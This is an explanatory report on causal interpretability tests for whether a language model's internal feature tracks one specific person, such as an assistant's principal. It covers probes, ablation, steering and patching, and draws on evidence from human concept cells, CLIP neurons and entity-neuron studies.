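# Causal tests for whether an internal feature of an AI model tracks one specific person

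## Features, interventions and the search for one person inside a network

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Between input and output, it works on long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. Most of their work concerns general concepts, such as a language or the refusal of a request. A narrower question is whether some part of the model's internal state represents one particular person. To test this causally, an experimenter changes that part and checks whether the model's answers change as they should if it represented that person.

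These tests matter in practice for AI systems that act for a principal, the person the system should serve. To tell the principal's wishes from a stranger's, the system must represent her in some form. Some researchers hope to build the system's objective out of that representation. This would work only if it represents the right individual, rather than her job title or whoever is typing.

Here, a feature is a part of a network's internal state that someone has proposed as a representation of something. The target person is the one individual a test is about. A candidate feature is one that a researcher suggests tracks the target person but has not yet shown to do so. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" more strictly, requiring its activity both to predict a concept and to bear on it causally, so an untested candidate does not yet count as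 a feature.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An uncommon surname often breaks into several tokens, so a person's name may have no token of its own. The network gives each token a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chat assistants, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there:

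new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier parts have added, ignoring some rescaling steps. An experimenter can therefore pick a layer and a token position, read or change the vector there, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The position matters when studying people's names because most language models process text from left to right, so the state at a first name cannot depend on the surname that follows it.

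An MLP contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and passes it through a nonlinear function, which gives a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector of its own to the residual stream, scaled by that number. Many current models have a gated version, in which a second weighted sum multiplies the first result before the neuron adds anything. "The neuron's value" is then ambiguous, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) settles on the number straight after the nonlinear function:

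a = σ(w · h)

Here h is the incoming vector, w holds the neuron's gate weights, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and σ is the nonlinear function.

Single neurons are the most concrete candidates for a person feature, and *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for such neurons. But one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, so switching it off may disturb all of them.

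### Directions and sparse-autoencoder latents

The alternative is to look for a pattern spread over many numbers. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the feature's value is the dot product of v with the current state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a linear feature this way.

Real residual streams have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an invented violinist, Clara Lindqvist, and suppose a model has learned from its training text what she plays. At the end of the prompt "The instrument that Clara Lindqvist plays is the", let the state be h₁ = (2, 1, 3), and let the candidate direction be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Reading the feature means computing

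h₁ · v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.0

For the same prompt about a certain pianist, let the state be h₂ = (1, −2, 4). The reading is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. Changing the feature means moving the state along v. If the experimenter adds 3v to h₁, the state becomes (3.8, 3.4, 3) and the reading rises to 5.0. This changes two of the three entries, but neither entry alone represents Lindqvist.

The leading explanation for why a network spreads its features out like this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its state has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a second feature lies along u = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then u · v = 0.48, so every unit of activity along u adds 0.48 to the reading along v. Zhao explains that such interference does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features are seldom active together. Any one person is a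 rare topic in almost any body of text, and a model can store facts about far more people than it has dimensions, so person features are natural candidates for superposition. If they do overlap, an edit meant for one person can also affect others. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with several meanings can arise without it.

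Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns from recorded states of the first. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write as follows (with the symbols adapted):

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is longer than h, and each of its entries is called a latent, whether or not it represents anything. Each latent's direction is a column of W_dec. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the state, and the second penalises large or numerous latent values, so that only a few latents are active at a time. In the toy example, a latent with encoder weights equal to v and a bias of −0.5 has the value 1.5 on the Lindqvist prompt and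 0 on the pianist prompt.

Cirillo and colleagues point out that an autoencoder may lack the concept a researcher wants, so the target person may have no latent. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the recorded data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. If the texts behind that data never mention a singer apart from her band, she could end up sharing a latent with it.

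### What a probe can and cannot show

The quickest way to look for a person inside a network is with a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal states as input. The researcher collects states from texts about the target person and from other texts, then trains the probe to predict which kind of text each state came from. If the probe does well on new texts, the states contain information that separates the two groups.

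This result is weaker than it sounds. The main difficulty, as Belinkov (2021) stated in *Probing Classifiers*, is that a probe's score does not show whether the original network uses the information. Suppose the state had a fourth entry that was 1 for every text about Lindqvist and 0 for every other text, but no later layer gave that entry any weight. A probe would be right every time, but the experimenter could set the entry to any value without changing the network's answers.

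*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes probes that detect, instead of the intended property, another that correlates with it in the training examples but not elsewhere. A Lindqvist probe, for example, might respond to Scandinavian surnames in texts about music. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that states with thousands of entries contain many accidental correlations that a classifier can exploit. Barez and colleagues describe a check in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from the first probe's. This guards against a classifier that could learn any labels it was given, but it does not rule out that the probe is responding to surnames.

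The meaning of a failed probe is less settled. *Representation in large language models* treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues are more cautious because the probe may be too weak. Their caution seems safer when the probe targets a single person, because there may be few labelled texts and the relevant direction may overlap with many others.

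*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that studying a probe's weights cannot replace experiments, because the features most closely aligned with a probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Conversely, according to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a state can affect the answer even where a probe recovers little from it. Probes remain an easy way to find candidate features, but showing that the network uses one requires an intervention.

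### Logits and log odds

An intervention needs a measure of its effect. At the end of its computation a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token A is

p(A) = e^(logit of A) / (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternatives, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. When only two answers matter, say "violin" and "piano", the sum in the formula cancels:

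ln( p(violin) / p(piano) ) = logit of violin − logit of piano

Log odds of 0 mean that the two answers are equally likely. Log odds of 1.5 mean that "violin" is about 4.5 times as likely as "piano", and negative values mean that "piano" is more likely.

The advantage of log odds over plain probabilities is clearest near the extremes. A rise of 1 in log odds takes a probability of 50% to about 73%, but takes 99% only to about 99.6%. The second change looks negligible as a probability, although the scores shift by the same amount. Zhao similarly recommends using the difference in logits between the correct token and a rival, because it often isolates the behaviour of interest better than the raw probability of one token.

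### Three ways to intervene

**Ablation** removes or suppresses a feature to see what the model can no longer do. If the feature is a direction v of length one, ablation subtracts the part of the state along v.

h → h − (h · v) v

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the feature. The simplest ablation of a neuron or a latent sets its value to zero. But zero is not always neutral. In the toy example, the pianist prompt gives a reading of −1.0, so a reading of zero is already part of the way towards Lindqvist. Cirillo and colleagues list a common substitute, mean ablation, which inserts the average value over a set of inputs. A null result is hard to interpret because the network may hold the same information elsewhere and still answer correctly.

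**Steering** adds to or amplifies a feature to see what behaviour appears.

h → h + αv

This edit tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour. The experimenter chooses the strength α, and a large enough α can push the model's internal state far from any that ordinary text would produce. Zhao adds that the edit may bypass the earlier computation that normally sets the feature. A direction that makes the model talk about Lindqvist may therefore not be the one it normally uses to recognise her.

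**Activation patching** copies an internal state, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another.

h₂ → h₁

This method, which some authors call an interchange intervention, tests whether the copied state carries the difference between the two inputs. To copy only the value along v, the experimenter replaces the second state, h₂, with h₂ + (h₁ · v − h₂ · v) v. The network itself produced the inserted value, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength. But the result depends heavily on the pair of inputs, because if they differ in the person's name, profession and country, a successful patch could be carrying any of the three.

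The toy example can illustrate all three edits. Let the logit of "violin" be the sum of the first two entries of the state, and the logit of "piano" be half the third entry.

| Run | State | Value along v | Log odds of "violin" against "piano" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist prompt, unedited | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lindqvist prompt, v ablated | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | −1.3 |
| Lindqvist prompt, steered with α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4, 3) | 5.0 | 5.7 |
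| Pianist prompt, unedited | (1, −2, 4) | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Pianist prompt, value along v patched in | (2.8, 0.4, 4) | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Ablation makes "piano" the more likely answer for Lindqvist, and steering makes "violin" nearly certain. The two unedited prompts differ by 4.5 in log odds. Patching one direction shifts the pianist's log odds by 4.2, and the remaining 0.3 comes from other parts of the state. In this example, each unit along v changes the log odds by exactly 1.4. In real networks, later layers respond nonlinearly to an edit, so doubling its size may not double its effect.

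The candidate direction v passed all three tests, but every number in the table would be the same if v represented violinists in general.

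## What it means for a feature to track one individual

A feature that tracks one person, and not violinists in general, has to meet four conditions:

- coverage: it responds to the person under every name, picture and description;
- exclusivity: it does not respond to anyone else;
- persistence: it survives changes in her job, looks or name;
- use: the model relies on it when an answer turns on who is meant.

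In this invented example, two women are called Maria Silva. The target person founded and runs an architecture practice in Porto. An AI assistant handles her correspondence there, and she is its principal. The namesake keeps the books for a tile supplier in the same city and writes to the practice most weeks.

Coverage is hard to achieve because the principal rarely appears under her full name. She is "M. Silva" on contracts, "Mia" to her brother, "the founder" on the website and "she" almost everywhere else. If the model accepts images, she also appears as a face in a site photograph. But a feature can respond to "the woman who left an umbrella on the train" as a mention of her only if the text or the model's knowledge connects that woman with her. It is reasonable to require coverage only where the model has the information to make that connection.

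Namesakes are the obvious hard case for exclusivity. A less obvious one is the sentence "Maria Silva's husband called". A feature that tracks Maria Silva may well be active there, since the sentence mentions her. Activity on "Rui called", which names her husband but doesn't mention her, is harder to reconcile with exclusivity. The experimenter therefore needs a rule for what counts as a mention and a threshold for what counts as a response.

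Persistence concerns changes in the person over time, whereas coverage concerns different ways of referring to her at one time. The principal might sell the practice, take a new surname or go grey. A harder case is an intruder taking over her email account, because the person changes while everything the assistant usually sees stays the same. The feature should then stop activating, but it can do so only if the intruder's messages contain some clue that someone else is writing.

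It matters whether the model uses the feature to answer questions such as "Can Maria Silva approve this invoice?", where the answer is yes if she is the principal and no if she is the bookkeeper. The feature could respond perfectly while the model took its answer from the sender's email address, so use is the one condition that can't be checked from recordings alone.

### Rivals that pass the easy tests

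An easy test compares the principal's messages with messages from strangers. A feature that tracks her would pass, but so would at least six other kinds of feature. A feature that passes might instead respond to the name string "Maria Silva", to the role of director, to a type of person (such as Portuguese architects), or to anyone familiar. It might respond to a position in the text, if the assistant's instructions always name the principal first. Or it might add up several traits (her name, city, profession and writing style) without requiring any one of them.

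The rival explanations lead to different predictions in harder cases, such as the one in the last column below, where the principal has left and another Portuguese architect writes as the new director.

| What the feature responds to | Namesake writes | Principal writes under a new surname | New director writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal herself | silent | active | silent |
| The name "Maria Silva" | active | silent | silent |
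| The role of director | silent | active | active |
| Portuguese architects | silent | active | active |
| Familiar people | active | weaker at first | silent at first, active later |
| Whoever the text names first | active if named first | active if named first | active if named first |
| A bundle of the principal's traits | partly active | slightly weaker | partly active |

A feature that tracks a role and one that tracks a type of person would give the same results in all three cases, so a researcher would need a fourth case to tell them apart, such as a message from an architect at another firm. A feature that tracks a bundle of traits is the hardest alternative to rule out. The more traits the bundle includes, the fewer other people will activate the feature, and the more closely a test person must resemble the principal to reveal the difference.

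### How far a clean exclusivity test goes

Suppose a researcher tries the feature on 100 randomly chosen other people and gets no false response. If the true rate of false responses is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So the researcher can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3%. Among eight billion people, that allows up to about 240 million false responses. If a test of n people produces no false responses, the bound is roughly 3/n, so testing 10,000 people would lower the possible number of false responses to 2.4 million. Lowering it below one would require testing more than 24 billion people, three times the world's population.

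Random sampling also tends to miss the people most easily confused with the target. Suppose 8,000 people in the world are called Maria Silva, or one in a million. A random sample of 100 would include one of them about once in 10,000 attempts, so a feature that detects only the name would nearly always pass. The researcher should therefore deliberately add near misses, such as the namesake, the successor, and a sister who is also an architect. Their results should be tallied separately, because they weren't drawn at random and can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate in the general population. In a closed setting, such as a practice that only 300 people write to, the researcher can test everyone, and the result holds until someone new writes.

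### Concept cells in the human brain

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about features that track one person. The 2021 review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to the 1960s. Lettvin suggested that some cells, now known as "grandmother cells", respond to a familiar person, such as one's grandmother. Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, or groups of cells, for complex things in general.

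The best-known evidence is in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The researchers recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight variants of the pictures that had produced a response. They recorded 993 units. A unit is the signal of one neuron, or of a few neighbours that the electrode could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, in most cases a person.

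One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, which shares no visual features with a face. It also responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman, a part she had played, but not to other images of Catwoman. This comparison keeps the role the same and changes the person. Only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name.

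*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reports that cells selective for one person also respond when a computer speaks that person's name. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) found that cells selective for a noun became active again at pronouns referring to it. In an example from ScienceAlert's *pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains study finds*, a cell for the cartoon ogre Shrek responded to "he" when an earlier sentence had mentioned Shrek, but not when Shrek was absent. Since the word was the same in both cases, the cell cannot have been responding to the word itself.

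The evidence that such units respond to only one person is weaker. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had also found a unit that responded to every picture of Jennifer Aniston by herself and to no other face in the set, but the 2021 review reports that it responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow too. Rey and colleagues describe a unit that responded to both Prince William and Kate Middleton.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea of one cell per person. Eight of their 51 consistent units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The recording sessions tested only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. If each cell responded to only one of many thousands of things, a set of fewer than 100 pictures would be very unlikely to include that thing.

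In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used recordings of 1,425 units from 34 sessions to estimate that a cell responds to about 0.54% of the things a person can recognise. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. Such a cell would still have about a 58% chance of not responding to any of 100 random pictures, so a lack of response to that many pictures is weak evidence for a grandmother cell, one that responds to only a single person or thing. They also raised the possibility that the cells signalled that something was familiar or recently seen, since the patients were shown celebrities, landmarks and their own relatives.

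The 2013 paper *An extension of the localist representation theory* takes the opposing view that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. It cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, and to nothing else in the session. It also cites a neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey and, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Part of the dispute is about whether a grandmother cell must respond to only one person or just respond most strongly to one. The Winfrey neuron could meet the weaker definition. Evidence that even the Hussein neuron meets the stricter one is limited, because the session tested only a small set of stimuli.

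*A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer challenge to the idea that a neuron tracks one individual rather than a bundle of traits. Patients viewed 500 pictures from 50 categories, and an image-recognition network mapped the pictures by visual similarity. Of 874 neurons, 89 responded to a particular region of the map. The network placed one picture of apples in an indoor scene among the chairs, and a neuron that responded to chairs also responded to that picture. A "person cell" that worked this way would respond to anyone whose appearance fell within its region of the map.

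Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, dispute a similar finding about faces. They object that the experimenters showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold, and that the responses came too late to reflect visual processing. They describe a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three men acted in the *Rocky* films. Physical appearance is a poor explanation for the response to the written name. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the response to Lundgren to an association the patient had learned. They may be right, but the cell fails exclusivity either way.

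Another result from 2005 complicates the idea of a false response. A unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the unit's activity matched the patient's belief rather than the building in the photograph. A model that cannot tell two people apart could have a feature that is wrong in the same way. The recordings also do not test the condition of use, because the researchers observed these cells without silencing or stimulating them.

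### Person neurons in CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the part of it that processes images in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) and found neurons that resembled the ones in patients. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied. The Trump neuron responded to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, but also to "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

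*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measures how selectively one neuron responds to Donald Trump. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand, chosen to cover different levels of activation. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. This doesn't show that the neuron responds only to pictures of him, since an image of a hat can be related to Trump without showing him. The researchers also compared responses to photographs of different people giving speeches at a microphone, which kept the situation roughly constant. The neuron responded more strongly to speakers whom people associate more closely with Trump. The paper describes such a neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak".

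On this view, exclusivity depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. A high threshold excludes Pence but may also exclude a blurred photograph of Trump, so greater exclusivity can mean less coverage. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons, without a dedicated neuron for each. The Trump neuron is part of the combination for Pence, so its response to him is not just noise, and ablating it could affect how the model represents both men.

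The rival name-string explanation also has some support here. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a Spider-Man neuron that responds to the character, to real spiders and to an image of the word "spider". Written text could also override the rest of a picture. Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog led the model to classify it as a piggy bank. Similarly, a stranger could activate any feature that responds to a person's written name by holding up a sign with that name on it.

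Whether a person gets a neuron seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly others react to them. Goh and colleagues thought that data collected in 2016, rather than 2019, would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. The founder of a small practice in Porto is unlikely to get one. For people like her, a model must rely on binding, which means linking a person to facts in the text it is processing.

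### Namesakes and aliases in language models

A model might represent a person with a recognisable pattern of activity even if no single neuron is dedicated to her. Bruera and Herbelot (2021), in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, tested an early version of this idea on 59 novels. They split each novel in half, built a vector for every character from each half, and checked whether the two vectors for the same character were closest to each other. They did the same for frequent common nouns, and every model matched the nouns better than the characters. In the two most advanced models, the researchers hid the name itself, so the vector could reflect only the surrounding words. Characters in the same novel talk to the same people and visit the same places, so the surrounding words don't distinguish them well.

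In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the internal states of five language models released between 2019 and 2024, using about 160,000 English sentences that mention people, places, teams and organisations. They fed each sentence to the model twice and recorded the state at the last token of the second mention, when the model had already seen the words on both sides of the mention. They compressed the states to 20 dimensions and measured how well mentions of the same entity grouped together.

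The measure has two parts. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to the right entity, which corresponds to exclusivity. Inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside its cluster, which corresponds to coverage. Suppose there are 10 mentions of the principal, and her cluster contains 12 mentions, 9 of them hers. Purity is 9/12 = 0.75 and inverse purity is 9/10 = 0.9. The F1 score combines them:

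F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82

Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against the difficulty of the mentions and reported the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names shared by different entities and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. In one version of Meta's Llama 2, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input and clearly separate by layer 8. The name string alone cannot explain this separation, because it is the same for both.

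Aliases caused more trouble. F1 fell to 0.5 when an entity's names had very little spelling in common, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. The model also answered factual questions less consistently across an organisation's different names when those names looked dissimilar. It gave its most common answer 71% of the time for 20 organisations with similar-looking names, but only 39% of the time for 20 with dissimilar names. Scattered internal states may be the cause, but some of the aliases may be too rare for the model to have learned.

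An experiment by Sakata and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model uses the identity information in its internal states. They patched the state of a mention, such as San Diego, into a prompt that asked which of two entities it referred to. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It could therefore often recover the identity from the state, but this doesn't show that it does so in ordinary text. Accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well separated the entity's states were.

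The method also cannot test exclusivity against people who are missing from the data. If a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama but the data mention only one of them, the score will not reflect the confusion. Similarly, a researcher who never includes the bookkeeper's messages could find a perfect cluster for the principal even if the model confuses the two.

### When the name is all there is

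*When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested language models' answers rather than their internal states. The benchmark covers 84 historical people from the Mongol world, whose names vary greatly between languages and scripts. A model sees two mentions and decides whether they refer to the same person, or abstains. Five of the pairs mention different people with identical names, such as two women both recorded as Oghul Qaimish.

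Given only the names, all five models failed on all five pairs. After the researchers added short descriptions from historical sources, with details such as dates, relatives and offices, the models got 24 of the 25 cases right and abstained on the other.

The zero can mislead because abstentions counted as wrong. Four of the five models abstained on most name-only pairs in the benchmark, which is sensible when the two names are identical and there is no other information. When those four did answer, they were right at least 96% of the time. The fifth, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, never abstained, so it must have said that each of the five pairs referred to the same person.

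Qwen3-8B was also less accurate when it saw names. On 108 pairs, it was right 94% of the time from the descriptions alone and 88% of the time with the names restored. The drop was not statistically significant, but in all 13 errors with the names restored, the model merged two different people. It had told ten of these pairs apart before it saw the names. An assistant with this weakness could have enough information to distinguish the architect from the bookkeeper and still treat them as one person once it read "Maria Silva" on both messages.

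## Ablation and activation: neurons tied to named people

A model's answers can reveal that it confuses two people, but finding which part of its internal state is responsible requires editing that state. The most direct attempt to do this for named individuals is *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, which looks for single neurons that a model uses to recall facts about one entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris. The paper calls these neurons entity cells, after the grandmother cells of neuroscience. All the entities it studies are popular, so they appeared many times in the model's training data.

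### Finding a candidate neuron

The researchers chose 200 entities from PopQA, a dataset of questions built from the public database Wikidata. They classed 48 as people, 82 as locations, 6 as organisations and 64 as other things, mostly films. They studied seven models from five families. Most of the figures below come from the model with the clearest results, Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

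For each entity, they fed the model short prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and recorded the value of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. By "value" they mean the number that multiplies the neuron's output vector. In a gated neuron, this number includes the second weighted sum, so it can be negative. Because neurons differ in their usual level of activity, the researchers rescaled each value a:

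z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

This mean and standard deviation are taken across the prompts about that entity. Both formulas have a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The neuron with the highest score in the whole network became the candidate feature.

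A neuron scores high if it responds strongly and by nearly the same amount to each prompt. This would be hard to do across many prompts, but the researchers used only two per entity. Suppose one neuron has z values of 12 and 10. Its mean is 11 and its standard deviation is 1, so it scores 121. Another has values of 4.0 and 4.1, and scores 4.05² / 0.05 ≈ 328. The second neuron responds less strongly but scores higher because its two values are closer together. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will have close values by luck. The researchers acknowledge that using two prompts can make the results for individual entities unstable.

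Luck is unlikely to explain most of the candidates, though. The ranking covered all 28 layers, but 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. If these neurons had ranked first by chance, the further training would probably have changed which ones came out on top.

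The formula doesn't compare the target with other entities, so a neuron that responded equally to every famous name could score as highly for Obama as one that responded only to him. In practice, almost every entity had its own top neuron, so such general neurons rarely ranked first. But the score alone is not evidence that a neuron is specific to one entity. That evidence has to come from the interventions.

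### Suppressing the neuron

The researchers next multiplied the candidate neuron's value by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. A factor of 0 is ordinary zero ablation. Negative factors reverse the sign of the neuron's contribution, which they call negative ablation.

Recall was scored from the log-probabilities of correct answers, with 1.0 meaning recall as good as in the unedited model. Replacing the entity's name with names the model had never seen gave a lower reference point. At a factor of −3, the score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, close to the level for an unknown name. The score for Donald Trump, the comparison case, fell only from 1.0 to 0.996.

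Although this edit is called ablation, scaling the neuron's output by −3 does more than remove it. If the neuron normally adds a vector to the residual stream, it now adds −3 times that vector. Relative to the unedited run, this subtracts the vector four times. One subtraction would remove the neuron's contribution, and the other three push the state in the opposite direction. The result at −3 therefore doesn't show how much recall would suffer if the neuron were absent.

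Trump's score may also have stayed stable because the Obama neuron is nearly inactive when the prompt is about Trump. Multiplying a value near zero by −3 leaves it near zero, so the model would run almost unedited. That would still be useful evidence that the neuron plays little part in ordinary recall about Trump, but the test would have changed the model's internal state much less on Trump prompts than on Obama prompts. An experimenter could apply the same change to both by subtracting the same fixed vector.

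Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed the suppression test, meaning the edit substantially reduced recall about the entity without broadly disrupting the model. People passed less often (26 of 48, or 54%) than other entities (105 of 152, or 69%). According to the researchers, famous entities were more likely to pass, though George Washington, Mark Twain and Elizabeth II all failed.

### Activating it in place of a name

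The second intervention tests whether the neuron can supply the identity when the name is missing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the position of X, they inserted the average internal state for the entities. The model thus had a generic entity to work with, but nothing to tell it which one. They then set the Obama neuron to

a = m + α(v − m)

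where m is the neuron's average value across entities, v is its value when the prompt names Obama, and α is the strength. The question was whether the model would now answer "Michelle".

They ran this test on the 131 entities that had passed suppression, with two questions for each. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Even with the real name in place, the model answered only 109 of the 262 questions correctly, so the researchers reported results for those 109. Activating the matching neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers. The average state alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating a neuron that belonged to a different entity. With up to five neurons activated together, 42 of 79 entities passed, compared with 41 when only one was activated.

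The control with the wrong neuron rules out the possibility that any strong push at that position would produce the right answer. The evidence is weaker on the strength of the push, because the researchers tried nine values of α for each entity (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200) and reported the one that worked best. Suppose the Obama neuron averages 0.5 across entities and reaches 6 when the prompt names him. Using α = 1 would set the neuron to its natural value of 6, while α = 200 would set it to about 1,100.

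Trying nine strengths also raises the chance of a lucky success. If an irrelevant neuron succeeded 1.8% of the time at any one strength, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in nine tries with probability 1 − 0.982⁹ ≈ 15%. That is far below 63.3%, so lucky successes alone cannot explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that choosing among strengths could still inflate the figure, and they call a test with a fixed strength an important next step. Success at α = 1 would be the most informative, because it would show that the neuron's natural value is enough.

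### Other spellings and other models

The researchers repeated the search with altered names to see whether the neuron depended on one spelling. Most variants of "Barack Obama", including misspellings, led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several languages and scripts. The Paris result is good evidence against a neuron that simply detects a particular string of letters, since the city's name in another script may share no letters with the English one.

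This supports coverage, but only for different forms of a name, and only one of the three examples, Obama, is a person. It doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to "the 44th president" or "he".

Most of the evidence is weaker outside the Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 123 candidates passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, 42 entities qualified for the activation test, meaning that they passed suppression and the model answered correctly when given the real name. Activating the matching neuron still beat the controls, but less clearly and consistently. The suppression results for Obama and Trump were also noisier, so the researchers added a cleaner comparison between London and Paris. Results were worse in the other model families, as the next table shows. An entity passed the activation test if activating its neuron gave the answer at least 30% of the probability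 that the real name gave it, and at least five percentage points more than either control.

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the last four models, the top neuron stayed the same only 30% to 50% of the time when the form of a name changed. In OLMo-7B, which had the best activation results of the four, suppressing the target's neuron also damaged recall about the control entity. Those models may spread something over many neurons that the method misses. Either way, a researcher cannot assume that a new model will have a single neuron for each famous person, let alone for an ordinary one.

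### Neurons shared by different entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* lists the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B for each of its 200 entities, and some neurons appear twice. The paper does not discuss these repeats, so the interpretation that follows is this report's own.

Helen of Troy and the city of Troy have the same top neuron, number 17460 in layer 2. It passes the suppression test for the city but fails it for Helen. Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end with the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at the last token of the name. Each neuron may therefore respond mainly to the shared word, such as "Troy" or "Madrid".

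The earlier words in a name can matter too, since Mexico and New Mexico end in the same word but have different top neurons. Jesus and "Jesus in Islam", which Wikidata lists separately, also have different neurons, and both pass. If the two entries count as one person, that is a failure of coverage.

The Madrid pair is the most revealing because both the city and the club pass the suppression test. Multiplying the same neuron by a negative factor damages recall about both. The neuron would have failed a stricter test that used the club as a control for the city. A neuron that passes the suppression test therefore matters for an entity and not for the chosen controls, but it may matter just as much for something closely related.

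Some of the 26 successes may also not involve a specific person. Five are the bare names David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter. Whoever wrote the original database entries may have had one particular David in mind, but the prompt "The origin of David" doesn't specify which one, so the neuron could represent the biblical king or the name. Three more are the gods Krishna, Rama and Thor, which the list counts as people. Excluding these eight leaves 18 successes.

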